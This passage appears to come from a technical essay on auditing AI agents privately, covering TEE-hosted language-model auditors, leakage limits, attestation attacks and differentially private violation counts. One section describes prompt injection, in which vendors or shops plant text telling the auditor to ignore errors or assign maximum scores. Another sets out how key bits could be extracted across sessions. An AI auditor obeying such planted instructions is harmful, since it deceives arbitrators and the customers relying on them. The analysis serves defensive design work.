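2. The auditor starts in the TEE. Its attestation covers the program, the ticket and a new signing key.
3. The vendor hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes, so it can't change a file once the questions begin.
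4. The arbitrator checks the attestation and asks a question.
5. The auditor lists, searches and reads the vendor's files until it can answer. If a file doesn't match its hash, the audit stops.
6. The auditor answers true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks any other output.

The vendor and the auditor each keep a hash chain of every request and reply, and both sign it as the audit proceeds. After each answer, the vendor countersigns the chain and the answer, and the auditor then signs a certificate for the arbitrator. The vendor can't later deny what it showed the auditor. But a vendor that dislikes an answer could refuse to countersign, so the contract should say that the vendor loses if the certificate is missing.

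At the end, the auditor writes a full report with the questions, the material it read and the reasons for each answer. It encrypts the report so that only the vendor can open it, and gives both sides a copy. Rowstron intends the report as evidence the vendor can produce in court if someone questions the audit. But the arbitrator can't read it, and so can't tell a careful answer from a careless one. If the customer loses and wants to appeal, she needs the vendor to open the report, but a vendor that has just won has little reason to do so. The contract could require the vendor to open it for whoever hears the appeal.

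The list of hashes dates from the start of the audit, perhaps months after the purchase, and the vendor could have altered the files by then. The auditor should therefore also check the files against a commitment made on the night of the purchase, although a match wouldn't show that the original entries were true.

Rowstron modelled the protocol in two formal verification tools, TLA+ and Tamarin. In these models, a vendor could not feed the auditor misleading data without leaving it in the signed record, and an attacker could not obtain the records by intercepting or replaying messages. The models don't measure how much the answers reveal, which the question limit is meant to restrict.

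### Eighty bits a session

One answer out of four possibilities carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. For a session of 40 questions, the bound is

leakage ≤ 40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

A session can produce at most 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ different sequences of answers, so it can't distinguish more than 2⁸⁰ possible versions of the records. This limit holds however cleverly the arbitrator words the questions. As long as the filter and the counter keep working, it holds even if a question tricks the language model into trying to reveal a secret.

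The bound covers only the answers, but the time the auditor takes could also reveal something, since a question that leads it to many files takes longer. Rowstron suggests returning every answer after the same delay, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this, and 40 such answers would take more than 13 hours. The length of the sealed report may also reveal a little, because encryption doesn't normally hide it.

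Rowstron argues that 80 bits is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, but this protects the key only within a single session. Someone who asks "Is the first bit of the key 1?" and continues through bit 40 still has 216 bits to guess, far too many for any computer. The next session can begin at bit 41, however, so seven sessions of yes-or-no questions recover the whole key. A questioner who also managed to exploit "unsure" and "error" might need only four sessions.

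The limit therefore has to hold across sessions. The auditor can't enforce that because it keeps no memory between sessions. The vendor could, since it issues the tickets, but it would have to add up the questions from everyone who might share answers. The vendor could also refuse a legitimate complaint on the excuse that the limit has been reached, so the body that appoints the arbitrators would be a better choice to keep the count.

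The number of bits revealed is also a poor measure of harm. A single yes-or-no answer could reveal the blood-pressure tablets to the customer's employer, and only a limit of zero questions would rule that out. (The privacy budget in differential privacy instead limits how much one person's data can change a published result.) Someone has to decide which questions are acceptable, and Rowstron suggests letting the prover approve each one before the auditor answers it. In a dispute, the arbitrator would need the power to overrule a vendor that rejected an awkward but relevant question.

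Many disputes also need far fewer than forty questions. In the boots case, the auditor only needs to ask whether the shop that received the $80 was on the customer's list at the time, so the ticket could allow one question, which would leak at most 2 bits.

### Twenty-one codebases

Rowstron tested the system on software. The test used 21 computer science papers whose code is public, treated the code as private, and asked five questions about each codebase:

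- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Does the code seem complete, and is there evidence that somebody has tested it?
- Is it of production quality or prototype quality?
- Does it implement all its cryptography correctly?

The auditor used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. The verifier broke the five questions into 23 to 54 smaller ones. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40, so a limit of 40 for the whole audit would have cut them short.

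The auditor answered "yes" in 37 of 42 cases for the first two questions. Rowstron inspected the five "no" answers and thought they were right. One codebase lacked the changes to the Linux kernel that its paper relied on, and another appeared to be nearly empty. A third lacked the scripts for its experiments, but its paper says that these are in a separate branch of the project, which the auditor apparently never received. That "no" was correct for the files the auditor had, but it may have been unfair to the researchers. An arbitrator could be misled in the same way if the vendor exported only some of its traces.

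As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a wrong paper chosen at random from the others. All 42 answers to the first two questions were "no", so the auditor doesn't approve whatever it sees, although telling two unrelated systems apart is easy. A harder case arose while Rowstron was writing the paper. An early draft described limits on questions, but the code did not yet contain those limits, and the system reported them missing, which is encouraging but only one example.

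The control also shows how consistent the answers are. The last three questions don't mention the paper, and the code had not changed, so all 63 answers to them should have stayed the same, but 18 (29%) changed. *Agentic Witnessing* gives this as less than 20% of the answers, which is true of all 105 (17%), but 42 of those are answers to the first two questions, which depend on the paper.

| Question | Answers that changed, out of 21 |
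|---|---|
| Complete and tested? | 6 |
| Production or prototype? | 4 |
| Cryptography correct? | 8 |

Rowstron found that the changed verdicts seemed to be borderline cases. That is plausible for "production or prototype", which is a matter of taste. It seems less plausible for whether cryptography is correct, which is closer to a question of fact, yet those answers changed most often. A customer who lost her refund on such an answer could reasonably ask for a second run. The arbitrator could require several runs to agree, but each run would use more of the question budget.

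Rowstron also gave the code, the papers and the system's verdicts to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the other 63 answers. In two of those 11, it found no sign of the flawed home-made cryptography that the system had reported. The comparison probably misses some errors, since the tool used the same model and had access to the verdicts it was checking. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

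### What the test left out

Rowstron's computer had no suitable TEE, so the test emulated both the TEE and its attestation. The language model ran on Google's servers, so Google received whatever the auditor sent to the model. In this version of the design, the prover supplies the account key for the model, so it can rely on its existing confidentiality agreement. But this also lets the prover choose which model judges its claim, so the two sides should agree on the model beforehand.

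*When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of TEEs for AI agents (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), warns that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the others it relies on. Here, the attestation would cover the auditor's program but not the remote model, so it would look the same if the provider replaced the model with a weaker one.

The alternative is to run a smaller open model entirely inside the TEE, an option Rowstron describes but did not evaluate. Newer graphics processors with TEE features may allow larger models. Bicakci notes that Microsoft already offers a language model inside a TEE, with a public list of approved versions. Forough and colleagues judge that parts of the technology are ready for targeted uses, but they found no established framework that protects an agent from end to end.

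Nobody in this test audited an agent's traces. Auditing a claim about one session might be easier than auditing a codebase, because there is less to read. The vendor's 1% claim would be harder to audit, because forty questions with 50 lookups each allow only 2,000 lookups, too few to open 10,000 traces one by one. The auditor could search the traces instead, but the vendor runs the search tool. Rowstron points out that the auditor can catch a vendor hiding a file from the search results if the auditor later opens that file. If the auditor never opens it, a hidden violation may go unnoticed.

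### Text that misleads the auditor

A language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction, so a dishonest vendor could plant a line in its files telling the auditor to ignore errors. This trick is known as prompt injection. Rowstron sees no way to keep such text from the auditor without making the audit worse, and relies on deterrence instead. The vendor has to plant the line before the audit starts, and the signed transcript preserves it as evidence. The arbitrator can also ask whether the files contain any attempt at prompt injection.

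However, the vendor holds both the files and the only key to the sealed report. An arbitrator who receives an incorrect answer of "true" has no obvious reason to doubt it, and would need the vendor's cooperation or a court order to check.

Deterrence is weaker still for agents' traces, because outsiders write much of their content. If the boot shop hid a sentence on its web page saying that it was an approved merchant, the trace would record that sentence as part of a tool result. The trace also includes the customer's messages. The vendor's signature would preserve any deceptive text from these sources, but it wouldn't deter the people who wrote it, because they don't sign anything.

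Bicakci addresses the same problem with applicants who hide instructions in grant proposals. In that design, software removes invisible text and control characters, flags phrases such as "assign maximum score", and records what it found along with hashes of the original and cleaned versions. Bicakci still regards prompt injection as an open problem. Cleaning also needs care in a dispute about an agent, because the hidden text may be evidence of what fooled the agent.

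### Attacks on the hardware

The arrangement depends on the chip's signature, and researchers have found several ways around it since late 2025. Some need physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers used a device costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract attestation keys from fully updated machines. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that makes a server keep reading old data, and used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TEE. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the board costs under $200 and no simple software patch can fix the weakness.

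Other attacks need control of the server's software but no added hardware. Tom's Hardware describes one from April 2026 that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. In November, researchers disclosed another attack on AMD's system that uses control of the server's basic software and a graphics card. They made a malicious program's attestation describe a harmless one, as The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports. AMD planned to send server makers platform firmware in December to protect against it.

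SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that an attacker can also divert a user's connection to the TEE, so that the user checks a genuine TEE but sends data to a different machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

Manufacturers don't promise to stop all such attacks. Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to resist the circuit-board attack, because it needs physical access. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* also excludes techniques that infer a program's activity from its memory use. Parties whose contract requires only "a TEE" accept these exclusions.

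A forged attestation is a greater danger to an audit than a leak to the vendor, because the vendor already has the records. A vendor that ran the TEE on its own server would have the access these attacks require, and could substitute a program that always answered in its favour. The audit should therefore run on up-to-date machines that neither side controls, such as a cloud company's. Both sides then have to trust that company not to carry out the attack itself.

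### Fixed tests instead of questions

An audit in a TEE doesn't need a language model as the auditor. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the auditor and a regulator agree in advance on test code and a set of test questions. The auditor encrypts these and sends them to the TEE, and the developer does the same with its model. The TEE runs the tests and publishes one overall result, with an attestation that ties it to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The developer doesn't see the questions, and the auditor doesn't see the model. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

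Unlike Rowstron, they used a real TEE, on Amazon's cloud. They ran three standard tests with 500 prompts each on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They had to compress the model because of memory limits, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed.

The TEE could not use a graphics processor, so the tests were slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on ordinary processors without it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but by the paper's own prices, that is the ratio between ordinary processors without the TEE and a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

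They also suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result harder to fake but the data easier to steal, because breaking any one of the TEEs exposes the data.

An attestable audit tests how a model behaves on prepared questions, so it can't show what the shopping agent did in March. But the same method could settle the vendor's 1% claim if the TEE, instead of a zero-knowledge proof, counted the rule-breaking sessions in the committed traces. Planted instructions would have no effect on a program that only compares and counts. Because the one question is fixed in advance, nobody could extract the customers' data by asking a series of questions.

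## What a differentially private summary can and cannot settle

An exact count can expose a single session even if nobody outside the vendor reads a trace. Suppose the vendor announces that 83 of March's 10,000 sessions broke the approval rule. A customer who used the agent only once then has her session deleted, and the vendor corrects the figure to 82. Anyone who compares the two announcements learns that her session broke the rule. The noise in a differentially private summary prevents this inference.

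The same noise stops the summary from settling the dispute over the boots. The summary can still settle the vendor's 1% claim if there are enough sessions and the vendor doesn't split its privacy budget across too many claims.

### The guarantee

Two sets of records are neighbours if they differ in only one session. A method M of producing summaries is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible published results,

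P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

P is a probability over the random noise, and e is about 2.718. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, changing one session can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely.

The δ allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. Awan and Slavković (2019), in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data*, advise keeping it far below one divided by the number of records. With δ = 1/10,000, the vendor could pick one of its 10,000 sessions at random, publish its whole trace and still satisfy the definition. The calculations below use δ = 0 unless otherwise noted.

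Definitions of neighbouring datasets differ in whether a session is removed or replaced with a different one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) points out that a replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a privacy budget stated for removals may have to double to cover replacements. For a simple count of violations, the budget does not need to double, because either change moves the count by at most one.

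### How much noise a count needs

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the true count is c, the probability density at a published value z is proportional to e^(−ε|z − c|). One session can change c by at most 1, so it changes |z − c| by at most 1 and the density by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

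If one session could move a figure by more than 1, the noise would have to grow in proportion. The largest possible change is the figure's sensitivity, written Δ. In 95% of cases the noise lies within

ln(20) × Δ/ε ≈ 3Δ/ε

of zero, in either direction. For a count with ε = 0.5, the margin is about 6.

This margin doesn't depend on the number of sessions. A margin of six is 0.06% of 10,000 sessions but 3% of 200, so a vendor with many customers can publish much more precise rates at the same level of privacy. Readers can round the published figure or turn it into a percentage without further loss of privacy, since no calculation on the figure can reveal more about a session than the figure did.

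All this assumes that the vendor sees the true records and adds the noise to the total. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes an alternative in which each user's device adds noise before sending anything. Users then don't have to trust whoever collects the data, but the total is less accurate. If each of the 10,000 sessions reported "violation" or "no violation" truthfully 62% of the time and falsely otherwise, as ε = 0.5 permits, the 95% margin on the total would be about 390, too wide to check a limit of 100. The vendor in this dispute already holds the traces, so local noise would hide little from it.

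### Why the summary can't settle the customer's claim

Suppose the arbitrator tries to decide the boots claim from the noisy count. Any method of doing so amounts to choosing a set S of published results that will lead them to conclude that her session broke the rule. Let D′ be the March records if her session complied, and D the same records if it didn't. The test's false-alarm rate is α = P(M(D′) ∈ S), and its detection rate is P(M(D) ∈ S). Since D and D′ are neighbours, the definition immediately gives

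detection rate ≤ e^ε × α + δ.

If the arbitrator accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test can detect a real violation at most about 8% of the time (1.65 × 5%). Declaring a violation at random in 5% of cases would do almost as well.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008) proved this limit for δ = 0 in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*. It holds even if the tester knows exactly how the vendor generates the noise. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended the result to other values of δ and proved the converse, so a method is differentially private exactly when every such test obeys both the limit above and the same limit with D and D′ swapped. Together, these limits imply that when ε = 0.5, a test with equal error rates in both directions is wrong at least about 38% of the time. A summary that could reliably settle her claim, with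 all other sessions fixed, would therefore not be private at this ε.

Knowing about every other session doesn't help the arbitrator. Suppose they know that exactly 82 of the other sessions broke the rule, so the true count is 82 or 83. To keep false alarms to 5%, they can declare a violation only if the noisy count exceeds 86.6. If the true count is 83, the noisy count will exceed that threshold about 8.2% of the time, which is exactly the limit.

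A larger privacy budget would improve the test but weaken every customer's privacy. With false alarms still at 5%, the maximum detection rate is 14% for ε = 1, 37% for ε = 2 and 95% for ε = 3. Publishing the same count repeatedly with fresh noise has the same effect, because readers can average out the noise. Six releases at ε = 0.5 add up to a budget of 3.

A summary can bear on her claim only through evidence from other sessions. Suppose a faulty update went out on the evening she bought the boots, and a noisy count puts the number of sessions that broke the rule that evening at 398 out of 400. Allowing for the margin of 6, at least 392 did, so hers very probably did too. This evidence would be just as strong if her session were missing from the data.

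*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis et al., 2017) makes explicit that the guarantee assumes the observer knows of no link between one record and the rest. Under that assumption, a private result can multiply the odds on what the record contains by at most e^ε, so at ε = 0.5 an arbitrator who began 50% sure could become at most 62% sure. But if the observer knows that either every record has some property or none does, a noisy count reveals whether any particular record has it. A summary may therefore help the customer win if the fault affected nearly every session, but not if hers was one of 83 affected sessions scattered among 10,000.

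### Auditing the noise is a different job

Researchers also use the phrase "auditing differential privacy" to mean testing whether software is as private as its designers promise. Annamalai and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the tester runs the software many times, with and without a planted record, and tries to tell from the output which runs included the record.

The detection limit can also be used to test a claimed ε. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected the planted record in 40% of runs, ε would have to be at least ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1. With enough runs to rule out luck, that result would disprove a claim of ε = 0.5.

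Such tests are useful because mistakes are common. Annamalai and colleagues cite work showing that most published versions of one well-known technique weren't differentially private, and the way computers round decimal numbers can undermine the privacy guarantee of even the Laplace mechanism. Early tests needed millions of runs, while some recent ones need only one. For complex systems, however, tests with fewer runs often measure far less leakage than the theory allows and can miss real faults. The US standards agency NIST has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

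An adjudicator who relies on the vendor's summary might want a test of this kind to reassure the customers, but the test would provide no evidence about whether the agent paid unapproved shops.

### The vendor's 1% claim

The vendor's claim allows up to 100 violations among March's 10,000 sessions. Suppose the vendor counts honestly, adds noise with ε = 0.5 and publishes 130. The 95% range for the true count is 124 to 136, which contradicts the claim. For a true count of 100 or fewer to produce 130, the noise would have to be at least 30, which happens about once in 6.5 million draws.

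The size of the population and the distance from the limit both affect the verdict:

| Sessions | Violations allowed | Noisy count | 95% range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 130 | 124 to 136 | Contradicted |
| 10,000 | 100 | 105 | 99 to 111 | Undecidable |
| 10,000 | 100 | 85 | 79 to 91 | Supported, if the records are complete |
| 200 | 2 | 3 | 0 to 9 | Undecidable |

With 200 sessions, the claim would be hard to support even if the agent had behaved perfectly. A true count of zero could easily produce a noisy count of 3 or 4, and the range would again extend well past the limit of 2. A vendor with no violations needs about 1,200 sessions before it can expect the summary to support its claim. The limit is then 12, and the noisy count will stay below 6 about 97.5% of the time, which is low enough to add the margin without exceeding the limit.

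Noise also reduces the allowance for missing records. An exact count of 83 allows for 17 unrecorded violations, but a noisy count of 85 whose range ends at 91 allows for only nine. The vendor therefore needs better evidence of coverage when it publishes a noisy count than when it discloses an exact one.

Unlike Zhao's verdicts, verdicts based on a differentially private summary have a small chance of error because of the noise. The parties should agree on the confidence level before anyone sees the figure, or each side will later choose the level that suits it.

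### Ten claims on one budget

A business partner might also ask how often the agent overspent, bought the wrong size or ignored a delivery date. The agent could have broken all of these rules in one session, so the answers together reveal more about that session than any single answer. Kairouz and colleagues restate the basic rule that the ε values of successive releases add up, as do the δ values.

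If the vendor has a total budget of 0.5 for March and divides it equally among ten claims, each gets ε = 0.05 and the margin grows from 6 to about 60. A noisy count of 130 could then reflect a true count anywhere from 70 to 190, so the 1% claim, which was clearly false before, can no longer be settled. To be 95% sure that all ten counts fall within their margins, the adjudicator would have to widen each margin to about 106.

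A tighter calculation of the total privacy loss helps only when there are many claims. If the parties accept a slightly larger δ, the total ε grows more slowly than the plain sum, at first roughly with the square root of the number of releases. Kairouz and colleagues calculated the largest possible reduction. For ten claims at ε = 0.05, their formula reduces the total from 0.5 to 0.4 only if δ rises to about 0.00012, which is more than one in 10,000 and so too large for this data. For a hundred claims on a budget of 0.5, even an older and looser formula cuts each margin from about 600 to about 320 with a δ of one in a million, but that is still too wide to check a limit of 100.

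The vendor doesn't have to divide the budget if the claims concern different sessions. It could publish one count for each of ten countries at the full ε = 0.5, since each session affects only one count.

Someone also has to decide which claims get a share of the privacy budget. A vendor that controlled the budget could use it all on claims it expected to win, so the contract should reserve part of it for questions the other side chooses.

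### Actions, sessions and customers

So far the noise has protected one session at a time. OpenDP calls what a guarantee protects the unit of privacy, and a vendor can choose a smaller or larger one. The smallest is a single event. NIST's example for *event-level privacy* is one transaction, which for the shopping agent would be one payment or other tool call. The largest common unit is a person, with everything they did. User-level privacy usually gives the same protection, but it protects less if someone opens several accounts.

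A customer who shops often gets much less protection from session-level noise than the published ε suggests. If she had 20 sessions in March, the ε for all of them together is 20 × 0.5 = 10. Her shopping could then make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, which is almost no protection. A reader might not learn what happened in any one session but could learn that she uses the agent constantly, or that it keeps breaking her rules.

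Protecting all of a customer's sessions together requires more noise than protecting each one separately. In OpenDP's example of a taxi dataset where one person may take up to ten trips, person-level privacy needs ten times as much noise as trip-level privacy. If a shopping customer can have up to 20 sessions, the margin on the vendor's count rises from 6 to about 120. The noisy count of 130 is then consistent with any true count from about 10 to 250, so it cannot settle the claim.

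The vendor could instead limit each customer's influence by counting at most two violations per customer, which brings the margin down to about 12. The cap can only lower the count, so a capped count of 130 would mean that at least 118 sessions broke the rule, which contradicts the claim. A capped count of 70 would not support the claim, because the cap might have removed dozens of violations affecting a few customers. The parties could also rewrite the claim to limit the number of customers affected, since each customer changes that number by at most one.

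*Lowering the cost of anonymization* discusses a compromise in which the publisher sets the noise for single actions but adds enough to give 99% of users a stated user-level guarantee. The most active 1% get a weaker one. Adding inactive users to the data weakens the overall protection even if the rule stays the same, because more of the ordinary users then fall into the top 1%. Other publishers protect only what a user did within a fixed period. A vendor that publishes every month should state whether its ε covers one month of a customer's activity or her whole history.

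### When the sessions are a sample

If an auditor checks only a sample of the sessions, sampling error adds to the uncertainty from the noise. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 of the 10,000 March sessions at random and publishes a noisy count of 13, the same 1.3% rate as before. If the month had exactly 100 violations, a sample of this size would typically contain between 4 and 16, and the noise adds a similar amount of uncertainty. The combined margin is about 8, so the claim is undecidable.

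Sampling error can add more uncertainty than privacy noise. If a contract limits how often the agent breaks the rule in general, rather than in March, then all 10,000 sessions are a sample of its behaviour. Sampling error gives a margin of about 20 around a count of 100, and noise at ε = 0.5 barely widens it. A noisy count of 130 would contradict the general claim. A noisy count of 110 would contradict the claim about March but leave the general one unsettled.

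Adding two approximate margins isn't accurate enough for small samples. Awan and Slavković derived the most powerful differentially private test for whether a proportion exceeds a limit. Their test adds a variant of Laplace noise to the count and accounts exactly for both the noise and the sampling. In their simulations with 30 records and ε = 1, the test kept its false-alarm rate at the intended 5%, while an older method based on the normal distribution did not. Once the vendor has published the noisy count, anyone can calculate a confidence interval from it without further loss of privacy.

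Sampling also adds some privacy if nobody outside the audit knows which sessions were sampled. With a secret 10% sample, the auditor could reduce the noise margin on the sample's count from 6 to about 1.5 and still give every March session a guarantee of ε = 0.5. The sampling error would remain, so the count of 13 would still be inconclusive.

### Opening one session while noise protects the rest

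The customer doesn't need privacy for the payment she is disputing, so she can agree to let the arbitrator open the $80 payment record and the relevant entry on her merchant list, which settles her claim. The vendor answers questions about March with noisy counts, which can settle its own claim. Her consent doesn't cover her brother's address, so the rest of the trace stays closed.

When many people consent and the results are public, readers can infer things about whoever is missing. Doudalis and colleagues call this the exclusion attack. Suppose a building lets people look up where a colleague is, except in the smokers' lounge. A search for Bob that returns nothing reveals that he is there. Similarly, if the vendor published every session without a pharmacy purchase, readers could guess what the missing customers had bought.

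Their remedy is to withhold some harmless records as well, so that a missing record isn't necessarily a sensitive one. If every sensitive record stays hidden, the guarantee requires hiding each harmless one with probability at least e^(−ε), which is 61% for ε = 0.5. That may suit research data, but an arbitrator can't decide a claim if the vendor has a 61% chance of withholding the record. In a dispute, it is better to show the record only to the arbitrator, so that there is no public list from which anyone could notice that somebody is missing.

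A related method protects some people's privacy while an investigator identifies others. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes an agency that searches a network of contacts for members of a targeted group, such as a terrorist cell. The agency starts from a known member and investigates that person's contacts, then their contacts, and so on. When it runs out of leads, it scores everyone else by how close they are to the members it has found, adds Laplace noise to the scores, and investigates people in order of noisy score until it finds another part of the group. The final list names targeted people but reveals little about whom any protected person knows.

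The privacy loss depends on how many separate parts of the group the search finds, not on how many people it investigates. Kearns and colleagues tested the method on two real networks, including one of 235,710 film actors, with simulated targets. The noisy search found nearly as many targets as an ordinary search when most targets were in one large cluster, but fell further behind when they were spread over several medium-sized clusters. In these tests, one protected person's contacts could make any outcome at most twice as likely, and only about 1.17 times as likely in the best case.

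For agents, the analogous approach would be to identify the sessions that broke the rule and protect the others. The analogy breaks down because the customers whose sessions broke the rule are victims, not suspects, and naming them without asking would add to the harm. Kearns and colleagues also assume that membership of the targeted group doesn't depend on the private data, but whether a session broke the rule depends on what it contains. They leave that case as an open question.

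Finally, their guarantee limits what the published list reveals, not what the investigator reads. They point out that an agency that ignored the network and investigated every person in the country would satisfy their definition perfectly. A least-privilege audit is meant to prevent that kind of reading, so the two protections work best together.

### Rare but grave violations

A violation rate counts all violations equally. Suppose 60 March sessions broke the approval rule, 59 of them by buying small items from unlisted shops and one by sending $40,000 to a fraudster. The noisy count would be about 60, which would support the vendor's 1% claim. The claim would also be true, but a business partner would learn nothing from it about the $40,000 payment.

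The partner could ask for a stricter claim, that no session sent more than $1,000 to an unapproved recipient. Differential privacy can't settle that either. A month with no such session and a month with one are neighbouring datasets, so at ε = 0.5 a test with a 5% false-alarm rate again has at most an 8% chance of detecting the difference. The noisy count would reveal violations 95% of the time only if there were about ten of them. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) describes finding unusual records and protecting privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and therefore publishes statistics about outliers instead of identifying them.

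Weighting violations by their cost doesn't solve the problem. If the agent can spend up to $50,000 in one session, the noise added to the total paid to unapproved shops must be large enough to hide a payment of that size, which means a margin of about $300,000. The vendor could cap each session's contribution at $500 and reduce the margin to $3,000, but the $40,000 would then count as $500.

Serious violations therefore need to be reported individually. The contract could require the vendor to report to the auditor every payment above a threshold, and to prove with a fixed program or a zero-knowledge proof that the committed records contain no other such payments. This would reveal, without noise, whether such a payment exists, which differential privacy is designed to hide, but it needn't reveal whose session it came from.

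## Differentially private summaries in practice

The vendor that promised a violation rate of at most 1% also counts the violations and draws the noise. Suppose the agent broke the approval rule in 103 of March's 10,000 sessions. With correctly drawn noise at ε = 0.5, the published count would usually fall within 6 of the true count, between 97 and 109, which is too high to support the claim. The vendor could instead publish 93, which gives a range of 87 to 99 and appears to support the claim. If the true count came out later, the vendor could blame chance, since correctly drawn noise puts the published count 10 or more below the true count about once in 300 draws.

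The vendor can't reveal the noise to prove it didn't cheat, because anyone could then subtract the noise and recover the exact count. In *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022), Biswas and Cormode describe noise as a "convenient smokescreen" for such cheating and give a protocol that prevents it.

### Proving that the noise was random

The protocol uses commitments that anyone can add together without opening them, like those in Gopalakrishna's proof about spending caps. For the March count, it would work as follows:

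1. For each session, the vendor commits to a 1 if the agent broke the rule and a 0 if it didn't. It proves in zero knowledge that every commitment contains a 0 or a 1, since a hidden −50 would cancel out fifty violations.
2. The vendor chooses a series of secret coins, each 0 or 1, commits to them, and proves that they too are all 0 or 1.
3. The vendor and the adjudicator flip one public coin for each secret coin. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals theirs, and the sum of the two numbers decides the coin, so neither side can steer it.
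4. Wherever the public coin is 1, the vendor turns the secret coin over. Otherwise it leaves the coin alone.
5. The vendor adds the number of violations to the number of coins that now show 1, and publishes the total with the matching combination of salts.
6. The adjudicator combines the commitments in the same way and checks that the result is a commitment to the published total.

The fourth step makes the noise both fair and secret. A fair public coin flip determines whether each secret coin is turned over, so the result is fair even if the vendor started with all zeros. The adjudicator doesn't know the secret coins' starting values, so it can't work out the final ones. If there are 400 coins, about 200 will show 1, and readers subtract 200 from the total.

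Coins are easy to check, but they add more noise than the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 0.5 and a δ of one in a million, 400 coins are enough, and they give a margin of about 20 instead of the Laplace mechanism's 6. A noisy count of 130 would still contradict the vendor's claim, but a count of 85 would no longer support it. Biswas and Cormode's more conservative formula requires about 5,800 coins, which would widen the margin to about 75, and even a count of 130 would not settle the claim.

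Biswas and Cormode measured about 19 seconds of computing for a million inputs on an ordinary Apple computer, nearly all of it spent on the coins. They also prove that no protocol of this kind can withstand both a vendor and an adjudicator with unlimited computing power, so their protocol's security depends on mathematical problems nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) extends the approach from counts to medians, which might suit a claim about how much an agent typically overspends.

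The proof shows that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the records are accurate or complete. A vendor that commits to a 0 for a session that broke the rule, or leaves the session out, still passes every check. Biswas and Cormode have a version for several servers in which the people who supply the data publish their own commitments, so a dishonest server can't omit anyone's data without being detected. This protection is missing when one organisation holds all the data, because it decides what to include.

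To close this gap, the vendor would have to prove that each 0 or 1 follows from a committed trace, and the adjudicator would still need evidence of coverage from outside the vendor's log. The boots customer couldn't close it by committing to her own 0 or 1, because customers often won't know that the agent broke a rule.

### Noisy counts in audits for racial bias

In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. It had only tables counting the algorithm's past decisions, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) recounts this case and tests whether such an audit would still work if the tables contained noise. This is the closest direct test of how differential privacy affects an audit's accuracy,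 although it concerns classifiers, not agents.

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits on two public datasets, one of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and one of 221,702 low-income people in New York State. They trained one model to predict which parolees would reoffend within three years and another to predict which New York residents had public health insurance, and kept 30% of each dataset for the audit. The auditor received only a confusion matrix for each racial group, a table that counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. They added Laplace noise to the counts, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 10. Each person is counted in only one cell across all the tables, so a single ε covers them all.

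The auditor used the noisy counts to calculate how differently the model treated the two groups. As a yardstick, Zaccour and colleagues took the 95% range that an audit of all the exact data would give. This table shows how many of the noisy estimates fell within that range when they had built a large racial disparity into the data:

| Audit sample | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
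| Parole, all 7,750 people | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Parole, 5,000 people | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Parole, 1,000 people | 12% | 41% | 52% |
| Insurance, all 66,525 people | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance, 5,000 people | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Insurance, 1,000 people | 4% | 8% | 20% |

They also tested small disparities, but the published figures for 1,000 and 5,000 people are identical there, which looks like a copying error.

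Much of the error in the smaller audits came from sampling. With 5,000 people, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 hardly helped. Without noise, 50% of estimates from a sample of about 1,550 parolees fell within the range, roughly the same share as with 1,000 parolees and ε = 1. An estimate outside the range can still point to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues found that at ε = 0.5 or more, an auditor with a sample of 1,000 people would be very unlikely to misjudge whether the model was biased.

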